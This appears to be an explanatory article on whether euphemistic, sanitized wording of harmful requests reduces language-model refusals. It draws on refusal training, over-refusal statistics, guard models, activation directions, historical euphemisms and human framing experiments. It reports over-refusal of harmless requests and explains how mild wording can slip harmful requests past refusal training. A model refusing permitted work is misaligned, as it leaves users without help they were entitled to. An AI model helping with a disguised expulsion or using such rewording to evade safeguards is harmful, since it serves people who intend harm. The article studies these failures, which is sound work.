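# Euphemistic and Sanitized Wording of Harmful Requests: Its Effect on Language Model Refusals and Moral Judgments

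## Softened wording and how a chat model decides to help or refuse

A euphemism is a mild or indirect expression used in place of a harsher or more direct one, such as "passed away" for "died". A dysphemism is a harsh expression used in place of a neutral or mild one, such as "death tax" for an inheritance tax. Most euphemisms are ordinary courtesy, and many phrases are euphemistic in one sentence and literal in another. Kühn, Mitrović and Granitzer (2024), in *Computational Approaches to the Detection of Lesser-Known Rhetorical Figures*, cite research in which euphemisms lowered the negative or offensive sentiment of a passage. They also cite research that found dysphemism common in implicit hate speech.

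Sanitized wording describes conduct that harms people with euphemisms. Bureaucratic wording presents the harm as an administrative procedure, as when officials say they are "relocating" people they are expelling. Clinical wording presents it as medicine or hygiene, as when Nazi doctors called the murder of disabled patients "euthanasia". Military wording presents it as an effect on a target, as when soldiers say they "neutralized" a person they killed. The psychologist Albert Bandura called the practice euphemistic labeling and argued that it lets people who do harm condemn themselves less.

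A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model trained to carry out requests in conversation and decline harmful ones. It usually has only the text of the conversation to go by. Someone who wants help with an expulsion may write "relocation" to disguise it, or because their office uses that word. Researchers have begun to test whether such wording changes what the model does.

### What a softer wording changes

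A rewording can change the connotation of the words, meaning the feeling they carry beyond their literal sense. It can also change the information about what is done, or the apparent purpose. The three often change together, as in this invented pair:

- "The administration will relocate the residents of the northern district by the end of March."
- "Soldiers will drive the people of the northern district out of their homes by the end of March and will not let them come back."

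The connotation has changed, because "relocate" and "residents" are words from housing notices. The information has changed even more, because the milder sentence leaves out the soldiers, the force and the ban on return. It would be just as true of a village that had asked to move away from a flood plain. The apparent purpose is the same, because neither sentence gives one, but it would change if the administration added "for their own safety" to the milder sentence.

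In any experiment on wording, a reader who objects less to the "relocation" may be responding to its pleasant tone, which would be a weakness of judgment, or may be responding sensibly to a sentence that describes a less harmful event. Changing only one word does not fully solve this problem, because "expel" implies that the people do not consent, while "relocate" leaves that open.

Careful experimenters therefore check what their rewording has changed. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, separate synonym swaps, which an independent judge must accept as preserving the meaning, from phrase deletions, which they treat as changes to the request. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, varies how directly a request states its aim (its explicitness) and has both model judges and human annotators confirm that the intent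 stays the same.

A respectable purpose does not always make a model more willing to help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more often when a claim of legal authority, either a lawyer's or a supreme court's, was placed before otherwise identical requests. With the supreme-court claim, a Llama model refused 15 or 16 of 200 requests, depending on the phrasing, far more than it refused with no claim. Mentioning courts may act as one more sign that the subject is dangerous.

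### How developers train refusal

A language model starts as a predictor of the next piece of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training on examples of the behavior they want. For safety, they pair harmful requests with refusals, and they usually mix in harmless requests with helpful answers so that the model stays useful. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training objective as a weighted sum:

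L = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests)

The loss measures how far the model's output is from the desired answer, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight refusal gets. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and some train with written principles. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, in which the model uses such principles to criticize and revise its own answers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares firm rules with trained judgment and says that rules make it harder to manipulate a model into bad behavior but often fail to cover every situation.

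Training a model on harmful requests paired with refusals doesn't show it which part of each request warranted the refusal. Xue and colleagues had another model remove the harm from such requests, leaving only harmless events and ordinary phrases for asking for help. They then took a version of Llama 3 whose safety training had been removed and trained it on the original requests and refusals. It refused under 4% of the harmless remnants before this training and 71% afterwards, with α at 0.2. It still refused 45% when the researchers paraphrased the remnants to be much less like the originals.

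Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it contains an alarming word. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to "kill a Python process", which means to stop a running program. The stock apology in refusals may be part of the cause. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the refusals in a training set into the stock apology ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the reason that follows it. A Llama model trained on both parts answered 39% of a set of harmless but alarming-looking questions, while one trained on the reasons alone answered 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set but rose from 2% to 6% on another. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock apology pushes a model to rely on surface words.

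If so, one should also expect the opposite error. A model that treats "blow up" as a sign of danger in a question about balloons may treat the absence of such words as a sign of safety.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI make a related criticism in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). They call older refusal training brittle when a request obscures the user's intent, because that training depends on inferring intent from the request. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same technical information about pyrotechnics. It fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the one whose wording was more suggestive of misuse. A single pair of requests cannot show how often this happens.

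Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the answer instead of the request. The reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. Wording still matters, because the policy also requires the model to decline when a user states a clear intent to harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Scoring the answer may also help less with something like an expulsion, where a timetable or form letter looks harmless but officials use it to do harm.

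Many services add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests as safe or unsafe before the main model sees them, or labels its answers afterwards. The operator can then block whatever the guard flags. Karne compares the main kinds: classifiers that developers train on labeled text, models that apply a written policy, and probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's internal numbers. A study that queries a model directly omits the guard model, so its results may differ from what users of the finished product see.

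### Counting refusals

A refusal rate is the share of requests, or of sampled answers, in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Deciding which answers count as refusals is harder than calculating the rate.

The older method of detecting refusals looks for stock phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), for example, counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and used a separate classifier to judge whether its content was safe. Phrase matching will count an answer as a refusal even if it apologizes and then helps. It can also miss implicit refusals, where the model declines without saying so. These made up about 10% of the refusals classified in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026).

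Newer studies mostly use another language model to judge each answer, and these judges make errors of their own. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested models on 100 unsafe prompts and found low refusal rates for Anthropic's models. Those models tended to point the user to support services without supplying the harmful help, but the judge counted this as engaging with the request. Karne avoids this problem by adding a third label, "deflected", to "complied" and "refused".

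Chat models answer the same request differently on different occasions, so researchers sample several answers. Zhang and colleagues sample ten per prompt and define the prompt's refusal rate as the share that contain a refusal. Karne samples eight and counts a request as answered if at least one of them complies. A model that complied once and refused seven times on every request would have a refusal rate of 87.5%, but Karne's rule would count every request as answered.

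*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the same fraction, computed over harmless requests only. Both rates are needed because a model that refused everything would look immune to euphemism. AI companies now publish both. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that violate its policy, compared with 97.27% for its predecessor. Their over-refusal rates were 0.08% and 0.05%, a difference well within the margins of error. Improving one measure can still worsen the other. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than the previous version but also over-refused more.

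### Recognition, judgment and compliance

Refusal rates answer only one of the questions about softened wording. It helps to keep three apart:

- **Recognition.** Does the model register that the words describe something harmful? Researchers ask it directly, or look at its internal numbers.
- **Judgment.** What moral view does the model state when someone asks whether the act is wrong, or how wrong?
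- **Compliance.** Does the model do what the user asks, whatever moral view it states?

The internal evidence on whether a model recognizes a request as harmful comes from activation directions. Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). An activation direction is a pattern in those numbers that tracks a property, such as how harmful a request seems. To find one, researchers typically run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then subtract the average activations for one set from those for the other. They can then measure the property in a new request by how far its activations lie along that direction. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction of this kind controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models.

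Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that the refusal direction does not measure harm in three open models. They measured harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and refusal at the end of the formatting that follows it. The two directions have little in common. In Llama 2, their similarity was about 0.1, where 1 would mean they were identical.

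To check that the difference was real, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A later study of a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), gives similar evidence. Harm was most visible in the middle layers, and the change that accompanies refusal grew much larger in the late ones.

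This separation allows errors in both directions. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness reading to classify requests that the models had handled wrongly. It labeled 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that had been refused as harmless, depending on the model. In most of these cases, then, the model had the right information but refused anyway.

Among harmful requests that the models had answered, the classifier labeled 94% as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. In some of these cases the model detected the harm but answered anyway, while in others it seems not to have detected the harm. When attackers rephrased requests persuasively, the classifier's label sometimes changed from harmful to harmless. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the classifier's accuracy depends on the examples used to build it, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

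The "relocation" example shows that a model's recognition of harm, its moral judgment and its decision to refuse can diverge. Suppose a user asks for a removal schedule. If the model fails to recognize the expulsion and treats it as a housing program, it may approve and help even though its moral standards are sound. If it recognizes the expulsion, it might call it a grave wrong when asked for a verdict and still write the schedule, because the request resembles routine office work and the training examples paired refusal with other kinds of phrasing. It might also refuse to summarize a history of the same expulsion for a student because it has classed the subject as forbidden.

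More than one of these explanations could account for a drop in refusals after softening. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a model that still represents the harm but fails to act on it needs a repair to the link between representation and action, while a model that has lost the representation needs more or better safety data. Developers cannot tell from refusal rates alone which fix to attempt.

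## Official euphemism: the historical record and the theories

Whether a language model recognizes the harm behind a mild phrase depends partly on its training text. That text includes official writing that uses the phrase and work in which historians, lawyers and journalists explain what the officials meant. Their sources, including letters, trial testimony and government inquiries, sometimes also show why officials chose the wording.

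### The Nazi language rules

Nazi officials described the murder of Europe's Jews in the language of transport and labor. Robinson and Berenbaum's *Nazi-Deutsch* lists different names for deportation to the death camps, depending on where the victims lived: "evacuation to the East" from central Europe, "recruitment for labor in the East" from the Netherlands and "resettlement" from Eastern Europe. Officials mostly called the killing itself "special treatment" (*Sonderbehandlung*), and daily reports at Auschwitz recorded the number of people gassed under the abbreviation "sb". The Ministry of Information also gave the press daily instructions on wording, known in German as *Sprachregelung*, or language rules.

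Much of this vocabulary served to keep the victims calm. The historian Raul Hilberg, whom Robinson and Berenbaum cite, thought it also hid the killing, at least psychologically, from the people who carried it out.

In April 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, banned the euphemism "special treatment of Jews" from a secret report on what its title called the "Final Solution". Richard Korherr, the SS's inspector of statistics, had compiled the figures. On 10 April Rudolf Brandt, of Himmler's personal staff, told Korherr in a letter that Himmler did not want the words to appear at all. Brandt dictated a replacement for one passage, in which Korherr was to write of the "transportation" of Jews to the "Russian East" and give the number who had "passed through" the camps. The Beate Klarsfeld Foundation's *The Holocaust and the Neo-Nazi Mythomania* (1978) reproduces this letter in translation,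 together with Korherr's reply of 28 April, which enclosed the changed report.

The published text of Korherr's *Statistical Report on the "Final Solution," known as the Korherr Report* (1943) uses the ordered wording next to a figure of 1,274,166 Jews for the camps of the General Government, the part of occupied Poland that Germany ran as a separate territory. Korherr seems to have missed one instance of the old wording, since a few lines further down the total for "evacuation" is still marked "incl. special treatment".

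Brandt gave no reason for the change, but other evidence points to concealment. In a letter to the chief of the Security Police, which the Beate Klarsfeld Foundation also reproduces, Himmler called the report good material for a later date, "namely for cover-up purposes". The blog post *Richard "I didn't know" Korherr* (Holocaust Controversies, 2007) quotes a postwar text that draws on Korherr's statements. According to that text, Himmler's staff ordered the new terms as camouflage because the security office had first chosen the "more transparent" term "special treatment". Jewish Virtual Library's *Compiling the Estimates on Numbers Exterminated* also describes the replacements as approved camouflage. If this is right, the old euphemism had become too well known to hide anything. Himmler was not consistent, though, since he left "Final Solution" in the title.

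Adolf Eichmann, who had organized deportations for the security office, relied on the vagueness of "special treatment" when Israel put him on trial in 1961. In testimony published by German History in Documents and Images, he told the court that the term could mean deportation in general, or sending prisoners to armaments work, then conceded that it "also means killing, yes". He had an obvious interest in the innocent meanings, but a term with several meanings does let its users claim an innocent one when asked what they meant.

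Witnesses and scholars disagree about how much the vocabulary hid from the officials themselves. The news agency JTA, in *Eichmann Completes His Testimony; Court Plans to Recess for a Week*, reported testimony from former Nazis that only a limited number of officers, including Eichmann, had known what "final solution" meant. Those witnesses had reason to play down what they knew. JTA also reported that Eichmann admitted falsifying the record of the 1942 Wannsee conference, where senior officials coordinated the killing, so the minutes are not a plain account of what the participants said. The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who covered Eichmann's trial, argued in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* that the language rules left officials aware of what they were doing but stopped them from equating it with what they had always known as murder.

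Historians can establish from these documents that officials used the words and, in Korherr's case, who ordered a change and probably why, but not that the words made anyone more willing to kill. Korherr's figures ran to the end of 1942, so the SS had already murdered the people in that passage when Himmler changed its wording. To show that the words had this effect, historians would have to know what the same officials would have done if they had used blunt words, which no archive records.

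### "Enhanced interrogation" and the word "torture"

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials used "enhanced interrogation" for a set of CIA methods that included prolonged sleep deprivation, locking prisoners in a box, and waterboarding, which makes a person feel that they are drowning. Government lawyers advised that the methods did not amount to torture. But Senator Dianne Feinstein personally concluded, in her foreword to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), that the CIA had tortured detainees "under any common meaning of the term".

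Torture is a crime, so calling the methods "enhanced interrogation" also implied that officials had not broken the law. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2014) compares the phrase to the advertising slogan "new and improved" and argues that it dulls the distress of the people who have to inflict the pain. But he lists it as only one of six features of the program, alongside lawyers' approval, medical supervision and design by psychologists. Any of these could have reassured an interrogator, and the record gives no way to separate the effect of the words from that of the legal memos.

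The effect on public language is easier to measure. In *Torture at Times*, Desai, Pineda and colleagues (2010) searched the archives of the four American newspapers with the largest circulations for "waterboarding" and older names such as "water cure". They found 668 relevant articles and recorded how each described the practice in its own voice, coding quotations separately. In two checks, an independent coder agreed with the original coding at least 83% of the time in every category.

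From 1931 to 1999, the *New York Times* called waterboarding torture, or implied that it was, in 44 of 54 news articles. From 2002 to 2008 it did so in 2 of 143, and one of those concerned Chile. Between the same periods, the *Los Angeles Times* went from 26 of 27 articles to 3 of 63. In the later period, the *Wall Street Journal* called it torture in 1 of 63 news articles and *USA Today* in none of 18. The *New York Times* mostly replaced "torture" with milder adjectives, above all "harsh", or described the procedure without characterizing it.

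The *New York Times* also called waterboarding torture in 28 of 33 articles about other countries, but in only 16 of 208 about the United States. This difference is hard to separate from the change over time, because 133 of those 208 articles concerned the War on Terror. The newspaper may have changed its standard after 2001, or it may always have been reluctant to use the word about Americans and had more stories about them to cover after 2001.

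The oldest articles support the second explanation. Between 1901 and 1925, when much of the coverage concerned American soldiers in the Philippines, the *New York Times* applied the label in only 10 of 84 articles. Desai and colleagues describe a consensus lasting almost a century before 2004, but their figures show one only from the 1930s. They acknowledge that their data do not identify a specific reason for the later shift.

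Bill Keller, then executive editor of the *New York Times*, called the study "somewhat misleading and tendentious", as iMediaEthics reported in *Study Finds 4 Biggest U.S. newspapers no longer calling Waterboarding Torture*. He argued that using the word "torture" would have meant taking sides in a political dispute. The press critic Jay Rosen, in PressThink's *Wrong side of your Orwell, mister editor* (2014), replied that the newspaper had been protecting its appearance of neutrality at the expense of plain English. He also noted that the ban was narrow, since reporters could still quote people who said "torture" and editorials could use the word freely. After 2002, 29 of 59 opinion pieces in the *New York Times* called waterboarding torture or implied that it was.

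In August 2014 Dean Baquet, the new executive editor of The New York Times, announced that the paper would begin using "torture" where it knew for sure that interrogators had inflicted pain on a prisoner to get information. American newspapers have therefore used different names for the same practice in news reports, editorials and quotations, sometimes in the same issue.

### The 2026 war with Iran

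The journalist James North, in an opinion piece for the Washington Monthly, collected phrases that American officials and broadcasters used about the war against Iran. They said the United States and Israel "took out" Iranian leaders, meaning killed them. They used "degrading targets" for the destruction of bridges, damage to power plants and the bombing of more than 20 universities and research centers. North first heard "taken out" in the late 1970s, from white soldiers in Rhodesia who were boasting about the guerrillas they had killed. He adds that the milder phrase avoids a legal question, because American law prohibits assassinating foreign leaders.

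North chose his examples and did not count them, so his article can't show how common the phrases were or how often broadcasters also said "killed". He claims the speakers meant to hide something, but the article doesn't show this. A presenter may repeat "take out" from habit, and some of the other phrases are defined military terms.

One of North's examples, "decapitate" for killing a country's leadership, complicates the usual idea of euphemism because the word is literally more violent than "kill". North argues that nobody who hears it pictures a beheading, and that it sounds more like a reshuffle in a badly run office. A listener has to know how people use the word, because its dictionary meaning is misleading.

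### Bandura, Orwell and Cohn

Bandura's theory is about the person who does the harm. In his account, people learn moral standards, compare their conduct with them and reproach themselves when it falls short. The prospect of self-reproach holds them back, but only when they see the act as one that their standards cover. People can avoid that comparison without giving up their standards, which Bandura called moral disengagement. The ways of doing so include euphemistic labeling, shifting responsibility to a superior, pointing to someone else's worse conduct and dehumanizing the victim.

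Bandura described several forms of euphemistic labeling. Speakers can substitute harmless words, as when pilots call bombing a target "servicing" it. They can describe an event as if nobody had caused it. They can also borrow the jargon of a respectable activity, as the Watergate conspirators did when they called a criminal conspiracy a "game plan" and themselves "team players".

Arendt's account of Eichmann fits this theory well, since his colleagues kept their ordinary idea of murder but did not apply it to their work. Himmler's order to Korherr fits less well, because Himmler expected to need a cover story later and so was thinking of other people's judgment, whatever effect the wording also had on his own conscience. Psychologists have since tested Bandura's claim in experiments, which, unlike the historical record, can compare the same act under two labels.

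George Orwell was more concerned with the audience. In his 1946 essay "Politics and the English Language", he argued that political writers use vague phrases to name things without calling up mental pictures of them. North quotes two of his examples, in which officials say "pacification" for bombing villages, driving out the inhabitants and burning the huts, and "transfer of population" for robbing peasants of their farms and sending them off along the roads.

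On Orwell's view, the damage comes mainly from missing detail. The phrase "transfer of population" is not especially pleasant, but it leaves out the peasants forced onto the roads. If Orwell is right, an abstract description should soften a reader's reaction even when its tone is neutral, and restoring the details should undo much of the effect. Orwell also thought that bad language corrupts thought, so a writer who relies on stock phrases ends up deceiving himself.

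Carol Cohn's argument goes further than Orwell's. In "Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals" (1987), she described learning to speak like the American nuclear strategists she spent time with. As she became fluent, she found it harder to express her own concerns. The strategists' vocabulary centered on weapons, so she could use it to discuss the survival of missiles but hardly the suffering of people. It had no real equivalent for "peace", and the nearest term was "strategic stability". Gusterson quotes her remark that this language has "enormous destructive power, but without emotional fallout". His own list of its terms includes "countervalue strike", meaning the nuclear destruction of a city.

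Cohn's claim is about a whole vocabulary, so replacing one term with a blunt one would not remove the limit she describes. Her own experience is good evidence that such a limit can be felt, but weaker evidence of how firm it is, since she was able to step outside the language and write about it. Gusterson also thinks that a euphemism can wear out. By 2014, he observed, writers increasingly put "enhanced interrogation" in ironic quotation marks, and the phrase lost its power to obscure once politicians openly said "torture".

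### Three predictions for language models

This history supports three competing predictions about how a language model will respond to sanitized wording, but they are inferences, not findings. They are based on how the words occur in text and how developers train refusal. Bandura's mechanism does not carry over directly because it works through self-reproach, and refusal training does not obviously give a model anything similar.

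The simplest explanation is that the model refuses based on surface words, as refusal training can teach it to do, so a harmful request without alarming words may get through. Himmler's replacement wording would then work on a model as he apparently hoped it would work on later readers. Such a model should refuse less often whenever the wording is milder, whether or not the euphemism is famous, and it should also refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words.

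A second possibility is that the model has learned the criticism along with the euphemism. People today rarely see "special treatment" in an SS document without an explanation beside it, and the same is true of much of a model's training text. A famous euphemism may then be as recognizable as the blunt term. It may even be a clearer signal of harm, since "kill" has many harmless uses and "Final Solution" has almost none. This explanation would be supported if a model refused requests with famous euphemisms about as often as blunt ones, but refused less often when the wording was equally mild and little known. Models may learn the criticism unevenly, because for years newspapers described waterboarding as "harsh" in their news pages while many of their editorials called it torture.

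Recognition would not guarantee refusal, however, any more than it stopped Arendt's officials, so an experimenter would have to test the two separately.

The remaining prediction is that the model treats mild words as evidence of a milder request, and is right to do so. Most people who write about an "evacuation" are dealing with a flood or a fire. The reasoning follows Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a request is harmful after one has seen a particular word:

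odds after seeing the word = odds before × (share of harmful requests that use the word ÷ share of harmless requests that use it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 requests about moving a population concerns a forced expulsion. If "evacuation" appears in 20% of these harmful requests and 40% of the harmless ones, its presence halves the odds of harm, and the probability falls to about 0.5%. If "drive out" appears in 10% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones, its presence multiplies the odds by 100, and the probability rises to about 50%. A model that answers the "evacuation" request and questions the "drive out" request is responding correctly to this difference in probability.

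Other details change the odds too. A ban on return, or armed guards on the trains, is rare in flood relief and common in expulsions. Once a request contains enough of these details, the choice between "evacuate" and "expel" should hardly matter. It would be a sign of sound inference if mild wording lowered a model's refusal rate when it left the harm uncertain, but not when other facts established the harm.

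The table compares each prediction with how often the model refuses the same request in blunt words.

| Prediction | Famous euphemism | Little-known mild wording, harm left open | Little-known mild wording, other facts establish the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by surface words | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Learned criticism | About as many | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
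| Mild words as evidence | About as many if the phrase has no innocent use | Fewer refusals | About as many |

The middle column can't separate the predictions, because all three explain why replacing a blunt word with a mild one would reduce refusals. Testing famous euphemisms can distinguish refusal based on surface words from the other two explanations. Requests whose other facts establish the harm can show whether the model is weighing evidence, but those facts have to avoid alarming words, or a model that reacts to such words would refuse for that reason. One model may also respond differently to different euphemisms, for example by treating "enhanced interrogation" as a known euphemism but "degrading targets" as a routine phrase.

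The age of a phrase matters for the same reason. Historians have had eighty years to explain "special treatment", but officials can coin a new phrase faster than critics can write about it. A model trained before criticism of a new phrase appeared would have only the official use to learn from.

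## Experiments on people: milder words and moral judgment

Psychologists usually test the effect of milder words by describing the same act in two ways and showing each description to a different group. If people are assigned to the groups at random, the groups should be alike on average, so a reliable difference in their answers comes from the wording. Most of these experiments ask people to judge what someone else has done, but a few ask them to make their own choice with real money at stake.

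### Killing and neutralizing

In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) ran four studies with 1,906 US residents. Participants read short statements about things people had done. Some statements contained a disagreeable term, such as "killing" or "torture", and others replaced it with an agreeable term of related meaning, such as "neutralizing" or "enhanced interrogation". In an everyday pair, a woman worked at either a slaughterhouse or a meat processing plant.

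In Studies 1 and 2 of *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021), people rated how much they agreed with an action, how true and how deceptive a statement about it was, and whether the statement was, strictly speaking, a lie. They judged the actions more favorably when the statement used an agreeable term. They judged statements with and without the agreeable term to be largely truthful and easy to distinguish from lies.

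The two terms in a pair rarely mean quite the same thing, as with "expel" and "relocate". A soldier can neutralize an opponent by capturing him, so participants who approved more of "neutralizing" may have pictured a less harmful event.

In Study 3, participants rated how trustworthy and moral the person making the statement was and how much criticism that person deserved. They rated speakers who used the agreeable or the disagreeable term as considerably more trustworthy and moral than speakers who lied. Walker told the University of Waterloo, for *The truth about doublespeak*, that avoiding false claims may give such a speaker "plausible deniability of dishonesty". Eichmann sought similar deniability when he told the court that "special treatment" could mean several things.

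Being rated above a liar doesn't show whether euphemism reduces trust in a speaker. Testing that would require comparing the speaker with someone who described the same act plainly. Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, made this kind of comparison for political language. His dissertation covers eight experiments with 4,828 participants, some of whom read about changes to voting rules. One side's wording was "expand voting rights", the other's was "reduce election security", and the non-partisan version was "relax voter ID requirements and expand mail-in voting".

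Partisans rated speakers who used their own side's wording as more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who used non-partisan wording. They rated speakers who used the other side's wording as untrustworthy, immoral and closed-minded. Democrats and Republicans also disagreed more about the events when each group read its own side's description.

This qualifies the original four studies, in which the statements came from an unknown speaker. Walker listed that as a limitation, along with the use of fictional people and events. Readers who know that a phrase comes from the army that dropped the bombs may discount it, unless they trust that army.

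### Which word does the work

Comparing an agreeable term with a disagreeable one also can't show whether the agreeable term makes the act look better, the disagreeable one makes it look worse, or both. Telling these possibilities apart requires at least one more wording that falls between the two.

Ohio University (2019) describes five experiments on interrogation, the last of which included a neutral label. Its 1,223 participants saw identical practices under one of four labels: "torture", "enhanced interrogation", "interrogation" or "harsh interrogation". People reacted more negatively to "torture" than to "enhanced interrogation", as in the four earlier experiments. But "interrogation" and "harsh interrogation" had about the same effect as "enhanced interrogation". Both liberals and conservatives showed this pattern.

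So the word "enhanced" seems to have contributed little, and people's reactions depended on whether they read the word "torture". Although "harsh" is hardly flattering, it softened reactions to the practices about as much as the CIA's own term did. If this result holds outside the experiment, the *New York Times*'s usual substitute, "harsh", would have been enough to soften its readers' reactions to waterboarding without the official language.

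"Torture" may be a special case. The word describes a practice, condemns it, and names a crime. A writer who uses it has already put the practice in a category that most people reject, while the other three labels let the reader decide whether it belongs there. Ordinary pairs such as "slaughterhouse" and "meat processing plant" do not differ in this way, so the harsher word may not account for the whole effect in every pair.

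### What remains when people know the facts

Walker and colleagues designed Study 4 to test whether the wording matters because the description is vague. Some participants read only the statement, as before, while others also received facts about the event. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the action. According to the researchers' 2022 conference summary of *Controlling the narrative*, the influence of the terms was "reduced (but not eliminated)" by the added detail.

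An example with invented numbers shows how to read this result. Suppose that on a 7-point scale people who read only the statement give the act 4.0 under the mild term and 2.5 under the harsh one, a gap of 1.5. Suppose that people who also know the facts give it 3.0 and 2.4, a gap of 0.6. Then:

- 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 points of the gap disappeared when people learned the facts. This part plausibly came from missing information.
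- 0.6 points survived. This part may come from connotation, or from something the added facts still left out.

In this example, nearly all the change is in the mild-term group, whose average falls from 4.0 to 3.0. That would mean the mild term had been hiding the harm. If the harsh-term group's average had risen instead, the harsh term would have been exaggerating the harm. The size of the gap alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

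If readers treated the mild word only as evidence of a milder act, they would stop relying on it once they knew the facts. Walker's participants relied on it less but did not stop. However, "reduced but not eliminated" could mean that anything from a trace to most of the original gap remained, so the finding does not show which cause has the larger effect.

Detail could also reduce the gap simply by making the text longer, so that one word is a smaller share of what participants read. Researchers could test this by adding facts irrelevant to the harm, which would lengthen the text without filling in what the euphemism left out.

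### Translating the euphemism

Another way to restore the missing information is to have people translate the phrase. Stanley and Neck (2024) tried this in *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments*, a series of studies on bribery and fraud with 3,081 participants in total. Participants judged other people's wrongdoing, described with either a euphemism or its direct equivalent. They considered the wrongdoing less severe when it was described with the euphemism, and were therefore less inclined to punish the wrongdoer.

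Stanley and Neck then explicitly prompted participants to reinterpret the euphemistic label as its blunt form. This reduced the effect on judgments of both severity and punishment but did not remove it. They wrote that participants "did not sufficiently adjust their judgments".

The remaining leniency cannot be due to people not knowing what the soft phrase refers to, because they had just turned it into "bribery" themselves. In the terms of the first section, they recognized the act but still judged it somewhat more leniently. One plausible reason is that people form an impression from the first description and then revise it too little.

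On a more charitable reading, participants who saw the mild phrase may have been judging a pettier bribe than the one the blunt group had in mind. A narrator who uses a mild phrase for a bribe may be hinting that it was small or customary, and readers can take that hint even if they correctly translate the phrase as "bribery." A study could rule this out by stating the sum paid and what it bought in both versions, and still asking for the translation.

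A finding about punishment has more practical use than one about approval, because jurors, regulators and managers are also third parties who decide how severely to treat someone else's conduct. However, they usually spend longer on a case and hear from more than one side.

### Connotation that word ratings miss

Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the effect in *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*. They wrote 40 headline-like vignettes about lying, professional misconduct and other breaches of norms. Each had a direct, a euphemistic and a harmless version, which differed in one word or phrase. The 38 participants read all 120 texts and rated each from 0 (no violation) to 5 (severe violation).

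| Version | Average severity |
|---|---|
| Direct | 4.09 |
| Euphemism | 3.61 |
| Harmless control | 0.74 |

The euphemisms lowered the rating by 0.48 points, about a seventh of the distance between the direct version and the harmless one. Participants still saw a serious violation, though a somewhat less serious one. In a pretest, a separate group of 50 people rated the same texts for inappropriateness from 1 to 3, and the gap was smaller, 2.14 against 2.01.

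Some of that gap may again reflect a difference in meaning. The researchers give "to lie" and "to conceal" as an example of a pair. In one vignette, a doctor asks a blood donor about his HIV status and the donor decides to conceal it. A donor can do that by refusing to answer, which at least warns the doctor, while a lie falsely reassures the doctor. Participants also saw every version of every story, so they could notice that only one word had changed and guess the study's purpose.

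To check whether simpler properties of the words could explain the ratings, the researchers controlled statistically for how common, long, pleasant and emotionally arousing each word was. The difference between direct and euphemistic versions shrank only a little, to about 0.43 points. If connotation were just the pleasantness of the word by itself, this control should have removed most of its contribution to the difference.

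But a word can carry connotations that people don't report when they rate it alone. In *Semantic prosody*, Hauser and Schwarz (2023) discuss the word "cause". People rate it as neutral, at 5.13 on a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant), but in ordinary writing it tends to be followed by negative things, above all "problems". Readers may pick up this association without being able to name it. Many official euphemisms could work in a similar way. "Processing", for example, has no obvious emotional tone but is mostly used about things like forms and shipments. An effect that remains after controlling for pleasantness could therefore still come from a difference in meaning or from this subtler kind of connotation.

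Gorodnicheva and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in the brain, focusing on two responses that researchers use to time the stages of reading. The N400, around 400 milliseconds after a word, is linked to how easily the word's meaning fits the context. The later P600 is linked to working the word into an interpretation of the whole. Direct words produced a larger P600 than euphemisms, but the N400 did not reliably differ. The researchers conclude that euphemism acts late, when readers evaluate the event, rather than when they first grasp the word.

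The harmless control words fit that account badly, because they described nothing wrong but also produced a larger P600 than the euphemisms did. The researchers suggest that harmless endings stood out because most of the stories contained a violation. That is reasonable, but it means that the size of the response is not a simple measure of how much moral weight a reader gives the event. The sample was small and the researchers did not preregister their plan, so the brain result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

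They also expected people who enjoy effortful thinking to be less affected, because earlier research on other kinds of framing had found this. They found no correlation, but with 38 participants they could have detected only a fairly strong one.
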